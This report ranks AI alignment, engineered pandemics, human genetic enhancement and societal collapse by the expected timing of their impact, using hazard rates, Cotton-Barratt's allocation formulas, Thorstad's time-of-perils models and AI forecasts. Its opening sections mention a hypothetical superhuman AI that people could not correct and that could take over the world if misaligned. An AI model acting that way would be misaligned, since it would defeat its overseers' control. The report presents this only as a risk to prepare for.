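# Which comes first: ranking AI alignment, biological risk, human genetic enhancement and societal collapse by the expected timing of their impact

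## What is being ranked, and what counts as soon?

Advanced artificial intelligence, biological catastrophe, human genetic enhancement and the collapse of civilisation could each change the lives of most people on Earth. Researchers who study global risks, and the donors and job-seekers who take their advice, often ask which will have a large impact first. A large impact here means an effect on the survival, numbers or abilities of a large part of humanity, or on who controls its future. The order matters for deciding where money and careers should go, because a problem that arrives in 2035 leaves less time to prepare than one that arrives in 2080, and because whichever comes first may change or prevent the others.

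An existential catastrophe kills all humans or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves recovery possible.

The four items are different kinds of things. Misaligned AI and engineered disease are hazards of technologies. Genetic enhancement is itself a technology that its supporters want to speed up. Societal collapse is an outcome that the others might cause, as might nuclear war or a run of failed harvests.

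### The four problems

Engineers build a modern AI system by running data through a network of adjustable numbers, trillions of them in the largest systems, and changing the numbers a little each time to bring the outputs closer to what they want. They do not write out the system's behaviour rule by rule, so they have no direct way to specify what it will aim at. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. The fear is that someone will build a system far more capable than people before alignment succeeds, and that people will then be unable to correct it. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of a careers guide by the non-profit 80,000 Hours for people who want to do good, estimates that about 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

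Most of this danger falls around the time when superhuman AI is first built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a danger a step risk in *Superintelligence*. This report uses the philosopher Toby Ord's term, transition risk, from *The Precipice* (2020). A state risk, by contrast, builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* entry gives the example of asteroids. If nobody deflects them, an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Delay always adds to a state risk, but its effect on a transition risk depends on what people do with the extra time. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the two kinds of risk using a patient with heart disease. The patient faces a small, accumulating daily chance of death, and can exchange it for an operation that carries a much larger immediate chance of death but offers many more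 years if it succeeds.

Biological risk combines a standing danger with a growing one. Major pandemics arise every few decades, and COVID-19, by 80,000 Hours' figures, most likely killed over 20 million people and did more than $10 trillion of economic damage. The danger is growing because the tools of genetic engineering get cheaper every year and more people can use them. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox strain that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, took the case as a sign that defence might not keep pace with offence.

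Reprogenetics, the technology behind the third problem, lets parents select or alter the genomes of their future children. Selection depends on polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up many small genetic differences. Supporters hope for people who are healthier, longer-lived and more able, and a few hope such people will help with AI. Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, have suggested that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could eventually help the world get through the building of superintelligence. The dangers include errors in altered genomes, unequal access and state pressure on parents. Even with better laboratories, the technology is slow because the children have to grow up, and a child born in 2027 turns twenty-two in 2049.

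Collapse has no single mechanism. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord describes a world in which a large catastrophe has ruined the environment and permanently reduced people to foraging. He also stresses risk factors, which may not destroy humanity's prospects themselves but make it more likely that something else will. He guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove perhaps a tenth of the coming century's existential risk. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of *The Precipice*, Maheshwari similarly argues that a pandemic that could not end humanity's long-term future by itself might bring permanent collapse in combination with other failures. Bostrom thought it uncertain whether survivors could rebuild, since earlier generations have used up much of the easily reached coal, oil and ore, though he thought surviving records of modern technology would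 help.

### Four marker events

To compare dates, one needs something datable. The table gives one marker event for each problem.

| Problem | Marker event | What makes its date awkward |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Transformative AI: able to take over the world if misaligned, or to double the rate of scientific and technological progress | The change is gradual, and it may turn out well |
| Biological catastrophe | An epidemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people | A much smaller epidemic would still be a disaster |
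| Genetic enhancement | The first sizeable group of strongly enhanced people reaching working age | "Sizeable" and "strongly" have no agreed values |
| Collapse | A worldwide loss of population and state capacity | It could take decades, or share a date with its cause |

The AI marker follows Toby Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*. Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud on a mountain, which is easy to see from the valley, although hikers in the first thin mist cannot agree whether they have reached it. A piece in *Nature* had already argued in February 2026 that existing systems count as artificial general intelligence. Ord therefore dates AI's effects on the world, which are easier to recognise and matter more for planning. He first describes the threshold as takeover ability or faster progress, but his own forecast requires both, which can only make the date later.

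Thresholds matter just as much for disease. COVID-19 killed about a quarter of one per cent of humanity, so the marker epidemic would have to be about forty times as deadly. 80,000 Hours discusses the chance of a pandemic in the next century that kills over 100 million people. That threshold is one-eighth as high, so a probability estimated for it does not carry over to the marker epidemic without further argument.

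The markers also differ in a way that no choice of threshold can fix. The epidemic and the collapse are themselves harms, whereas transformative AI may arrive without causing a disaster. Someone who is certain that it will arrive by 2050, and who thinks alignment has a 10% chance of failing disastrously, would date the marker to 2050 at the latest but still put the chance of catastrophe at only 10%.

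### Hazard rates and cumulative probability

For a state risk the natural measure is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. Call it *h*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. If the rate stays constant, the chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, and so the chance that the event happens at some point in those years is

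1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

A hazard of 1% a year gives a 9.6% chance of the event within ten years, 39.5% within fifty and 63% within a hundred. These figures are lower than the sum of the yearly rates because the event can happen for the first time only once. *What is existential security* explains that a very low but steady yearly risk practically guarantees a catastrophe if it goes on long enough, which is why Ord's idea of lasting safety requires the risk to keep falling or to be extremely low.

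Few of the rates that matter here are constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of some engineered epidemic is 0.5% in the first decade, 1% in the second and 2% in the third. The chance of at least one is then about 5% over the first ten years and about 30% over thirty. If the rate stayed at 0.5%, the thirty-year chance would be 14%, but the ten-year chance would be the same, so someone who looked only at the coming decade would not see the difference.

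With a transition risk, the hazard is close to zero until the technology exists, peaks while people learn to handle it, and perhaps declines afterwards. The transition may also create a lasting state risk, as the invention of nuclear weapons did.

### One forecast, several dates

Even a constant hazard can be accurately summarized by three very different dates. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the average wait is 100 years. The median, the point by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, comes after 69 years. The mode, the single most likely year, is next year, because the event can first happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened before then.

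AI forecasts are similarly skewed, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail to the right. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for expecting powerful AI early. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks has its mode in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and the middle 80% of his distribution runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. A newspaper could accurately report his prediction as 2028, 2030 or "perhaps not for 25 years". Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. In July 2026 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

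Ord suspects that many quarrels about AI timing come from people describing different parts of the same curve. That seems partly right, but some of the disagreement is real. In 2023, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a sceptic of early dates, gave very different medians for the same event. Ranking two problems requires using the same statistic for both, because comparing the early edge of an AI forecast with the median for an epidemic will put AI first almost regardless of the evidence.

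### Three rankings

People who ask which problem comes first may be asking for any of three lists.

One list ranks events by expected date of impact, usually the median. This works poorly for events that may never happen. If collapse has a 20% chance of ever occurring, it has no median date, and ranking it by the date expected if it does occur can make it look imminent even though it is unlikely.

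Another way to rank the problems is by their probability within a fixed period, which can reverse the order. Suppose a group of enhanced children, already born, will reach working age in exactly twenty years, and an epidemic has a constant hazard of 1% a year. By median date, the children come first by nearly fifty years. But the epidemic has an almost 10% chance of happening in the next ten years, when none of the children will have reached working age. An earlier median also doesn't guarantee that a problem arrives first. If transformative AI were certain to come in twelve years, the epidemic would still come first about one time in nine.

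The last list is ordered by the date when work must start. This is the date of the marker minus the lead time, which is the time between starting work and having a result that helps. Work on a problem thirty years away must start within five years if the remedy takes twenty-five years to build, which is sooner than for a problem ten years away whose remedy takes two years to build, where work can start in eight years.

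### Where the question came from

Bostrom faced the question of which comes first in 2002, while listing ways humanity might permanently lose its potential, including genetic decline. He reasoned that advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people seemed to have fewer children, so selection over a long period might produce a more fertile but less intelligent species. But he noted that measured IQ had risen sharply over the previous century, although it was unclear whether important abilities had really improved, and that genetic engineering was approaching the point where parents could choose genes that correlate with intelligence and health.

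Bostrom's last reply was that natural selection in humans is so slow that other developments will make the issue moot before selection has any significant effect. This argument holds even if his first two fail, and it needs no estimate of how bad the decline would be. But it works only when one process is much slower than the other, here taking many generations rather than a few decades, so it helps little in deciding whether AI or an engineered epidemic comes first. Bostrom ordered his list of sudden extinctions roughly by probability, not by date, with badly programmed superintelligence one place above a genetically engineered pathogen. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion.

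In an undated essay, *Orders of Doom*, Ben Hoffman argues more bluntly that order matters: "The most important risk may just be the next one". His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. Hoffman writes that Petrov might have worked out that safe AI was the larger problem, but that not starting a nuclear war was more urgent, and the world owes him more for that than it would for half a design for safe AI. Hoffman applies the same reasoning to societal collapse, which would wipe out progress already made against later dangers.

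Petrov, however, knew which risk was next, and nobody knows that when forecasts overlap as widely as those for AI and disease. Hoffman also allows for a contrary case, in which dangerous and safe AI are both feasible soon and safe AI deserves the work first because it would also protect people from the other risks.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Most people who compare problems in this way use a test with three parts. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* calls solvability, is how readily extra work makes progress. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns the three into quantities that multiply:

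good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person).

The middle terms cancel, leaving the quantity on the left. Other things being equal, an extra worker adds ten times as much value if the scale is ten times larger, and about a tenth as much if there are already ten times the resources.

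The formula does not include a date. In the forum thread *Should we consider "urgency" as a factor of cause prioritization?*, jackchang110 (2023) proposed urgency as a fourth factor. Pablo, a commenter, objected that the units would no longer cancel, and preferred to treat urgency as a rule of thumb for finding promising problems. Charlie Guthmann answered that the formula describes the value of work only at the present moment, so anyone planning a sequence of choices has to let its terms change over time. Both are right, so timing belongs inside the existing factors.

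Timing affects neglectedness because a problem due in 2080 may attract thousands of workers before then, so today's headcount overstates how neglected it is. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has no general way to correct for this. Timing also affects tractability, because people can see more clearly what to do about a nearer danger. Another commenter in the thread quotes Ord making both points in *The Precipice*, where he favours work on risks that are "soon, sudden, and sharp" ("sharp" risks give few smaller warnings first). Timing affects scale when an earlier catastrophe would destroy the benefits of solving a later problem.

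Guthmann used the example of a student with a quiz on Monday worth 10% of the grade and a test on Friday, on different material, worth 20%. The student should revise for the quiz first, even though the test is worth more, because the days after the quiz are enough to prepare for the test. If the test needed two weeks of revision, the student might have to prioritize it over the quiz.

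## When does an earlier problem deserve more work?

The student with a quiz on Monday knew roughly how much revision each paper needed, but nobody knows how much research would make advanced AI safe, or how much preparation would stop an engineered epidemic. An argument for working on the nearest problem first therefore has to allow for uncertainty about how hard each problem is, as well as when it will arrive. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addressed this problem. In 2014 Ord set out reasons why an hour of work might be worth more at one time than at another, and in 2015 Cotton-Barratt built a formula around a reason Ord had missed.

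### Waiting and starting early

Ord's case for delay rests on what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood or what would help against it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, he imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. Waiting could have helped her choose her work better, since she may learn afterwards that AI was not the main danger, that she chose the wrong part of it, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work without her.

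Other kinds of work also benefit from an early start. Course setting means finding out that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, and the sooner someone does that, the less effort is wasted. Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. The earlier someone earns a degree, the more years they have to use it.

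Growth means using work now to produce more work later. Money invested at a few per cent above inflation buys twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought recruitment could do far better. He suggested that an hour spent building a young movement could yield perhaps a hundred hours later, until the movement has reached most of the people it is likely to attract. He also warned that fast growth can change a movement's values or cause it to collapse.

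Ord's last reason for starting early is serial depth. Some work has stages that must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. He was least sure of this reason because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most. Genetic enhancement is a stronger example than any of his because it has to wait for children to grow up.

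Ord thought specialised research done now might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much now as later. He therefore recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into direction, skills and recruitment, and leaving more of the specialised research for later decades. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a danger is credible or gives the subject enough academic standing to attract many more researchers.

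That advice depended on when AI was expected to arrive. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Among the most eminent, the median was 2050. That left 25 to 35 years. The decade he wanted for preparation ended in 2024, and his current median for transformative AI is only about twelve years away. By his own reasoning, work on AI should by now have shifted a long way towards direct research.

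### A formula for early and late arrival

The later AI arrives, the more people will have worked on making it safe by then. Where each additional worker achieves less than the one before, an extra worker today is therefore more valuable if AI arrives early. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put this into numbers for two scenarios. In the "soon" scenario, S, roughly human-level AI arrives within twenty years. In the "later" scenario, L, it arrives in the fifty years after that. For either scenario X:

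- p(X) is the probability that people will have to face X.
- m(X) is the chance that one extra unit of work on X, done now, solves it.
- v(X) is the expected value of that unit, which comes from its chance of averting an existential catastrophe.
- r(X) is the total relevant work that X will have received by the time people need a solution, if X is the scenario that happens.
- n(X) is the relevance of a unit of work done now, compared with work done when the problem is close. This is the correction for nearsightedness.

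A unit of work on scenario X helps only if X happens and the work makes the difference. Its value is therefore v(X) = p(X) × m(X), where p(X) is the probability that X happens and m(X) is the probability that the work makes the difference if it does. The hard part is estimating m(X).

Suppose nobody knows whether a problem will take a hundred person-years to solve or a million, and people think the answer equally likely to lie in each of the four tenfold steps between those figures. Raising the total from 100 to 1,000 person-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 100,000 to 1,000,000 also adds 25 points, at a thousand times the cost. In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of r(X). The slope of a logarithm is 1/r, so one more unit adds an amount proportional to 1/r(X), or to n(X)/r(X) after the correction for relevance. Dividing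 the value for S by the value for L gives

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

The last fraction is inverted because an extra unit of work is worth less where there is already more work. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, and 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3. By these estimates, an extra unit of work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as one aimed at late AI, even though respondents typically thought AI was more than four times as likely to arrive late.

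This assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model has the opposite fault. Let h(X) be the work already done on X, and suppose that the total grows exponentially because every contribution attracts others. Someone who adds 1% to the total today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. Under the logarithmic rule, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success however large the total has become, so it no longer matters when people need the solution. What does matter is how big a share one unit is of the work done so far, and that share is proportional to 1/h(X):

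v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

The median estimate for h(L)/h(S) was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. A unit of work is now worth about one and a half times as much in the later scenario as in the earlier one.

Both models treat late arrival as 4.5 times as likely as early arrival, so the early case needs more than a 4.5-fold advantage from the other terms to come out ahead. In the first model it gets a 15-fold advantage, mostly because a unit of work aimed at late AI is added to a total ten times as large. In the second model that unit grows as fast as the total, so the early case keeps only the threefold advantage of its smaller stock of past work, which is not enough. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models.

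The individual estimates varied a great deal.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The first model gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every term and 153 with the highest. The second ranges from 0.17 to 17. Probably no respondent held all the lowest or all the highest estimates, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's could turn a definite preference for early scenarios into a definite preference for late ones.

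The result also depends heavily on the logarithm, as he acknowledged. If the effect of an extra unit fell only with the square root of total effort, the factor of 10 would shrink to 3.2 and the first model would give almost exactly 1, a tie. If it fell with the square of total effort, the model would give 33 from the same inputs.

Neither scenario came out ahead of the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity in one would often be better than a typical opportunity in the other. Cotton-Barratt leaned weakly towards more work on early AI, partly for a reason outside the models. People hate to look silly, and someone who spends twenty years preparing for something with a 1% chance of happening will appear to have wasted those years 99 times in 100.

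### The same formula in 2026

Those inputs are opinions from 2015, and the first has since changed a lot. In 2026 the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. That puts at least 75% of the probability within twenty years and at most 25% after that. The ratio is therefore at least 3, compared with the 2015 median of 0.22. If the other medians are unchanged, the first model gives at least 45 and the second at least 9, so both now favour the early case.

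Ord's much broader forecast for transformative AI makes little difference. Interpolating between his median and the ends of his 80% interval on a logarithmic time scale gives about a 60% chance of transformative AI in the next twenty years and a 24% chance in the fifty years after that. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.5, and the two models give about 38 and 7.5.

These large numbers are less useful than they look. They still use guesses from 2015 about relevance and total work, and the field has changed since. If AI will probably arrive within twenty years, people are choosing between preparing for the next few years and preparing for the decade or two after that. Cotton-Barratt invited readers to move the boundary between the earlier and later periods. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, and the same interpolation gives about 44% for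 the following twenty, so the ratio of the earlier probability to the later one falls back to 0.45.

With that boundary, and assuming work done now is equally relevant to both cases, the first model favours the early case if the later one will receive more than 2.2 times as much work in total. That seems likely, because even a field that never grew would, leaving aside past work, put three times as many person-years into a problem due in fifteen years as into one due in five. In the second model, equal past work on both cases gives 0.45, which favours the later one, so the models disagree as they did in 2015, but with different dates.

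*Timelines to what?* does a similar calculation with other weights. It multiplies AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view of how much each period should count in decisions by estimates of how much a person could achieve in each. About 44% of the resulting weight falls before 2029, 24% in 2029 to 2032, 19% in 2033 to 2036 and 13% later. Replying to Ord's 2026 essay, Greenblatt argued that most people should focus on the early arrival of AI, because it is riskier and more neglected, and because less of the world will have changed by then. He also argued that work aimed at early arrival should carry over fairly well if AI arrives late, and better than work aimed at late arrival would if AI arrives early.

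### Comparing two different risks

In an appendix Cotton-Barratt extends the method to any two existential risks, A and B. The first model gains one term:

v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × c(A)/c(B) × n(A)/n(B) × r(B)/r(A).

The term c(X) accounts for uncertainty about the problem's difficulty. If the possible levels of difficulty span six powers of ten, each tenfold increase in work adds half as much to the chance of success as it would if they spanned three. The range is unlikely to be as wide as sixty powers of ten, so c(X) rarely changes the answer much.

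The probabilities have to be absolute, not conditional on avoiding an earlier catastrophe. If the world has an 80% chance of getting far enough undisturbed for the later danger to arise, and the danger then has a 25% chance of arising, p is 20%. The risk of an earlier catastrophe lowers p, which reduces the value of preparing for the later danger.

The inputs below are invented. The early problem is due in thirteen years and the late one in fifty, and both fields grow by about 11% a year.

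| Invented input | Early problem | Late problem | Factor for the early problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of having to face it | 5% | 20% | 0.25 |
| Range of possible difficulty | 4 powers of ten | 6 powers of ten | 1.5 |
| Relevance of work done now | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Total work by the due date | 20,000 person-years | 200,000 person-years | 10 |
| Work done so far | 5,000 person-years | 1,000 person-years | 0.2 |

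The first model uses the first four rows and gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 2 × 10 = 7.5, so an extra person should work on the early problem. The second replaces relevance and total work with work done so far and gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.075, so an extra person should work on the late problem, where they would do thirteen times as much good.

These calculations differ only in whether a year of work brings in more work. Someone testing a filter for hospital ventilation should rely mainly on the first answer, while someone founding a field or training its first students should rely mainly on the second. Cotton-Barratt similarly concluded that people who work on the later AI scenario do most of their good by attracting others, and should choose their projects accordingly.

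The formula also leaves out some effects of the four problems in this ranking, because it counts only averted existential catastrophes. An epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would count only for its chance of leading to a permanent catastrophe, and the hoped-for benefits of genetic enhancement would not count at all.

### Is an early rescue worth less if other dangers remain?

Cotton-Barratt treats averting a catastrophe in 2030 as worth the same as averting one in 2060. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) drops that assumption. Two researchers at Forethought separately estimated how good the future would be if AI did not take over, depending on when AI research becomes fully automated. One put the value 29% higher for 2035 than for 2027, and the other 54% higher. They thought a handful of people would be more likely to seize control if automation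 came very early, while authoritarian governments would have more influence if it came as late as 2045. They concluded that people who can start direct work immediately should aim at the earlier dates, and that funders should aim closer to 2035. They also said the order might have been reversed if they had made the estimates on another day. Either way, an adjustment by a factor of about 1.5 is small compared with the spread in Cotton-Barratt's inputs.

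The philosopher David Thorstad raised a more serious difficulty, which is that humanity gains little by escaping one catastrophe if another soon follows. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) develops the point from a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and *High risk, low reward* is his later version. In his formulas, which don't use the v and r defined above, v is the value of one century of human existence and r is the chance of extinction per century.

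If both stay constant, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n, as with a yearly hazard rate. Adding v for each century survived gives an expected future worth

v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century this is only four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it is 999.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v for the century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, a total of v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = **f × v**.

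So halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. The first cut removes ten times as much risk, but the future it protects is a tenth as long. A one-point reduction is therefore worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth a twentieth of a century at 20% and half a century at 2%. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one century.

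Thorstad also tested other assumptions. If the value of each century grows linearly, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth still gains only half of v. If the value grows quadratically, the same cut gains 4.5v. If the value stays constant but the risk falls by a tenth in every future century, the gain is five-ninths of v. These gains are small only compared with the astronomical figures Thorstad was disputing. A tenth of v is worth a decade of all human life, and he allows that some efforts to reduce risk may be worth their cost for the sake of people alive today.

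The result also bears on Ben Hoffman's idea that the most important risk may be the next one. Suppose an early danger has a 10% chance of ending humanity, and a later one has a 50% chance if humanity survives the first. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Cutting the early danger by one percentage point raises it to 45.5%, while cutting the later danger by one point raises it to 45.9%, nearly twice the gain. These figures would be the same if the dangers came in the other order. The only extra benefit of reducing the earlier danger is a better chance of living through the years between the two. Those years are a large part of the total in Thorstad's risky world, but a tiny part if the future is long. The case for working on the next risk therefore needs another reason, such as the shortage of time and workers in Cotton-Barratt's first model.

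### If the danger passes

The gain from reducing risk now becomes much larger if risk is high for a while and then falls. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the time of perils. If it lasts N centuries at risk r, followed by a lower risk *r*ₗ for ever, the gain from a cut this century is

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ.

The first part is the extra value expected during the dangerous period, and it can never exceed v. The second is the improved chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by what that period is worth. For a 10% cut in a risk of 20% per century, Thorstad's results include these:

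| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

He compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance on every day of a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive until Monday, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day, so they would do better to enjoy the time.

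Thorstad doubts that humanity is in the position of the first person. New technology created the present risks, so further technology might well create more. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that even if all countries united, decision-makers would be responsible for at most about twenty times as many people as live in one of the larger countries today, so they would treat existential risk as at most about twenty times as important. Others hope for space settlements, which would help against asteroids but much less against a hostile AI or an engineered disease.

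Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* made much the same argument. Thorstad answers that risk rises with consumption in the model, whereas the risks that most worry pessimists rise with technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, but countries have good reason to let others pay for global safety.

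He sets aside, as too large for a paper, the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. For a ranking that includes AI, this argument matters more than any of the others. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the danger from superintelligence is a transition risk, so it does not belong in a formula that repeats the same risk every century. It adds that if humanity survives the transition, a benevolent superintelligence might remove the other dangers, although it would have to do so permanently. If that is right, work on AI is more valuable because it is the route to the safe period, whether or not AI comes first.

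Another reply is that even if risk never falls close to zero, a future that ends early could still be immensely valuable. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that very advanced technology might produce an enormous amount of welfare in a short time. This undermines the assumption of a constant v, though it also makes speeding up good technology look more attractive.

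Thorstad's objections show that nobody has established that the danger will pass soon, but they don't show that it won't. The table suggests that even a modest chance of it passing soon makes the 10% cut much more valuable. Someone who gives a one in ten chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the cut at about 16v, which is 160 times its value if the danger were certain to continue. The value stays near f × v only for someone who thinks the danger is very unlikely to pass soon, or who refuses on principle to let small chances of huge gains decide the matter.

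### Saving the money for later

Donors can also invest now and spend when they know more. *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) presents the economist Philip Trammell's case for doing so. A fund that earns 5% a year above inflation doubles in about fourteen years and grows 130-fold in a century, and its managers will have learned a great deal by then. This approach combines Ord's points about growth and nearsightedness, since the money can go to whichever problem turns out to matter.

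Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, points out that a donor who is not the only funder of a good must consider how their spending changes what the others do. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who differ in how much they care about the future. In the simplest settings, the patient funders spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing late. In an earlier version of the paper, patient funders invest everything they own for long periods.

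A donor does more good by waiting if, roughly, the fund's yearly return is higher than the yearly chance of losing the money or its purpose plus the yearly rise in the cost of doing the same good. With a 5% return, a 1% chance of loss and costs rising by 2%, waiting increases the good the donor can do by about 2% a year. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that nobody has a simple model of how that cost changes over time for existential risk.

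The calculation gives a different result for AI alignment, because money meant to make the first very powerful systems safe is of little use once they exist. A median twelve years away, like Ord's, corresponds to a hazard rate of about 5.6% a year if the rate is constant, which exceeds the 5% return. The Metaculus median implies a rate nearer 15%.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes a model in which humanity survives only if enough safety research exists when AI arrives. Spending early makes the research more likely to be ready if AI comes soon, while spending later pays for more research in total. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should probably spend more now. It cites an estimate that funding in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good, grew by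 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, reaching about $46 billion. Such growth strengthens the case for spending early because a donor who waits adds to a much larger pool, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) objects to waiting even when the cause is poverty. A donor could give $10 billion to poor people today, and those who preferred to have more later could put their share in an index fund themselves. The objection is weaker for global risks, because the future people who would benefit cannot receive the money now and choose for themselves.

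Saving money for later makes the most sense when the danger will last. A fund for fighting epidemics will still be useful in 2060 if no great epidemic has happened by then, and quite possibly even if one has. But a fund for aligning the first superhuman AI may be useful for only a few years.

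## When is AI likely to transform the world, and how long does that leave for alignment?

How long a fund for aligning AI stays useful depends on how far off transformative AI is. Some fields are already changing quickly. In software, the best models by July often completed tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). In mathematics, an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture in May, and in October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The centre thought the attacks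 were faster and cheaper than before, but not new in kind (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

These effects are large, but they are arriving one field at a time, so the marker has no precise date. Besides takeover ability and faster progress, Ord gives the example of AI making half of all people permanently unemployable. The first of these changes might come years before the last.

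The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, divides progress toward superintelligence into four stages. AI first takes over coding at the leading AI company, then takes over the rest of AI research, then becomes at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and finally becomes much better than the best humans at those tasks, which is superintelligence. Doubling the overall pace of technological progress would also require AI to be useful in laboratories and factories, where experiments take time no matter how intelligent the experimenter is.

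### Forecasting the automated coder

The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts the automated coder's arrival from the growth of effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power behind an AI with the efficiency gains from better algorithms.

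The difficulty is deciding how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The forecasters first used time horizons, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a human professional would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and have doubled about every four months since. But nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough.

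In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue and relies on a guess about how much the company will earn when it has an automated coder. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track the uplift minus 1 and, in the simplest version, assume that this difference doubles at a constant rate.

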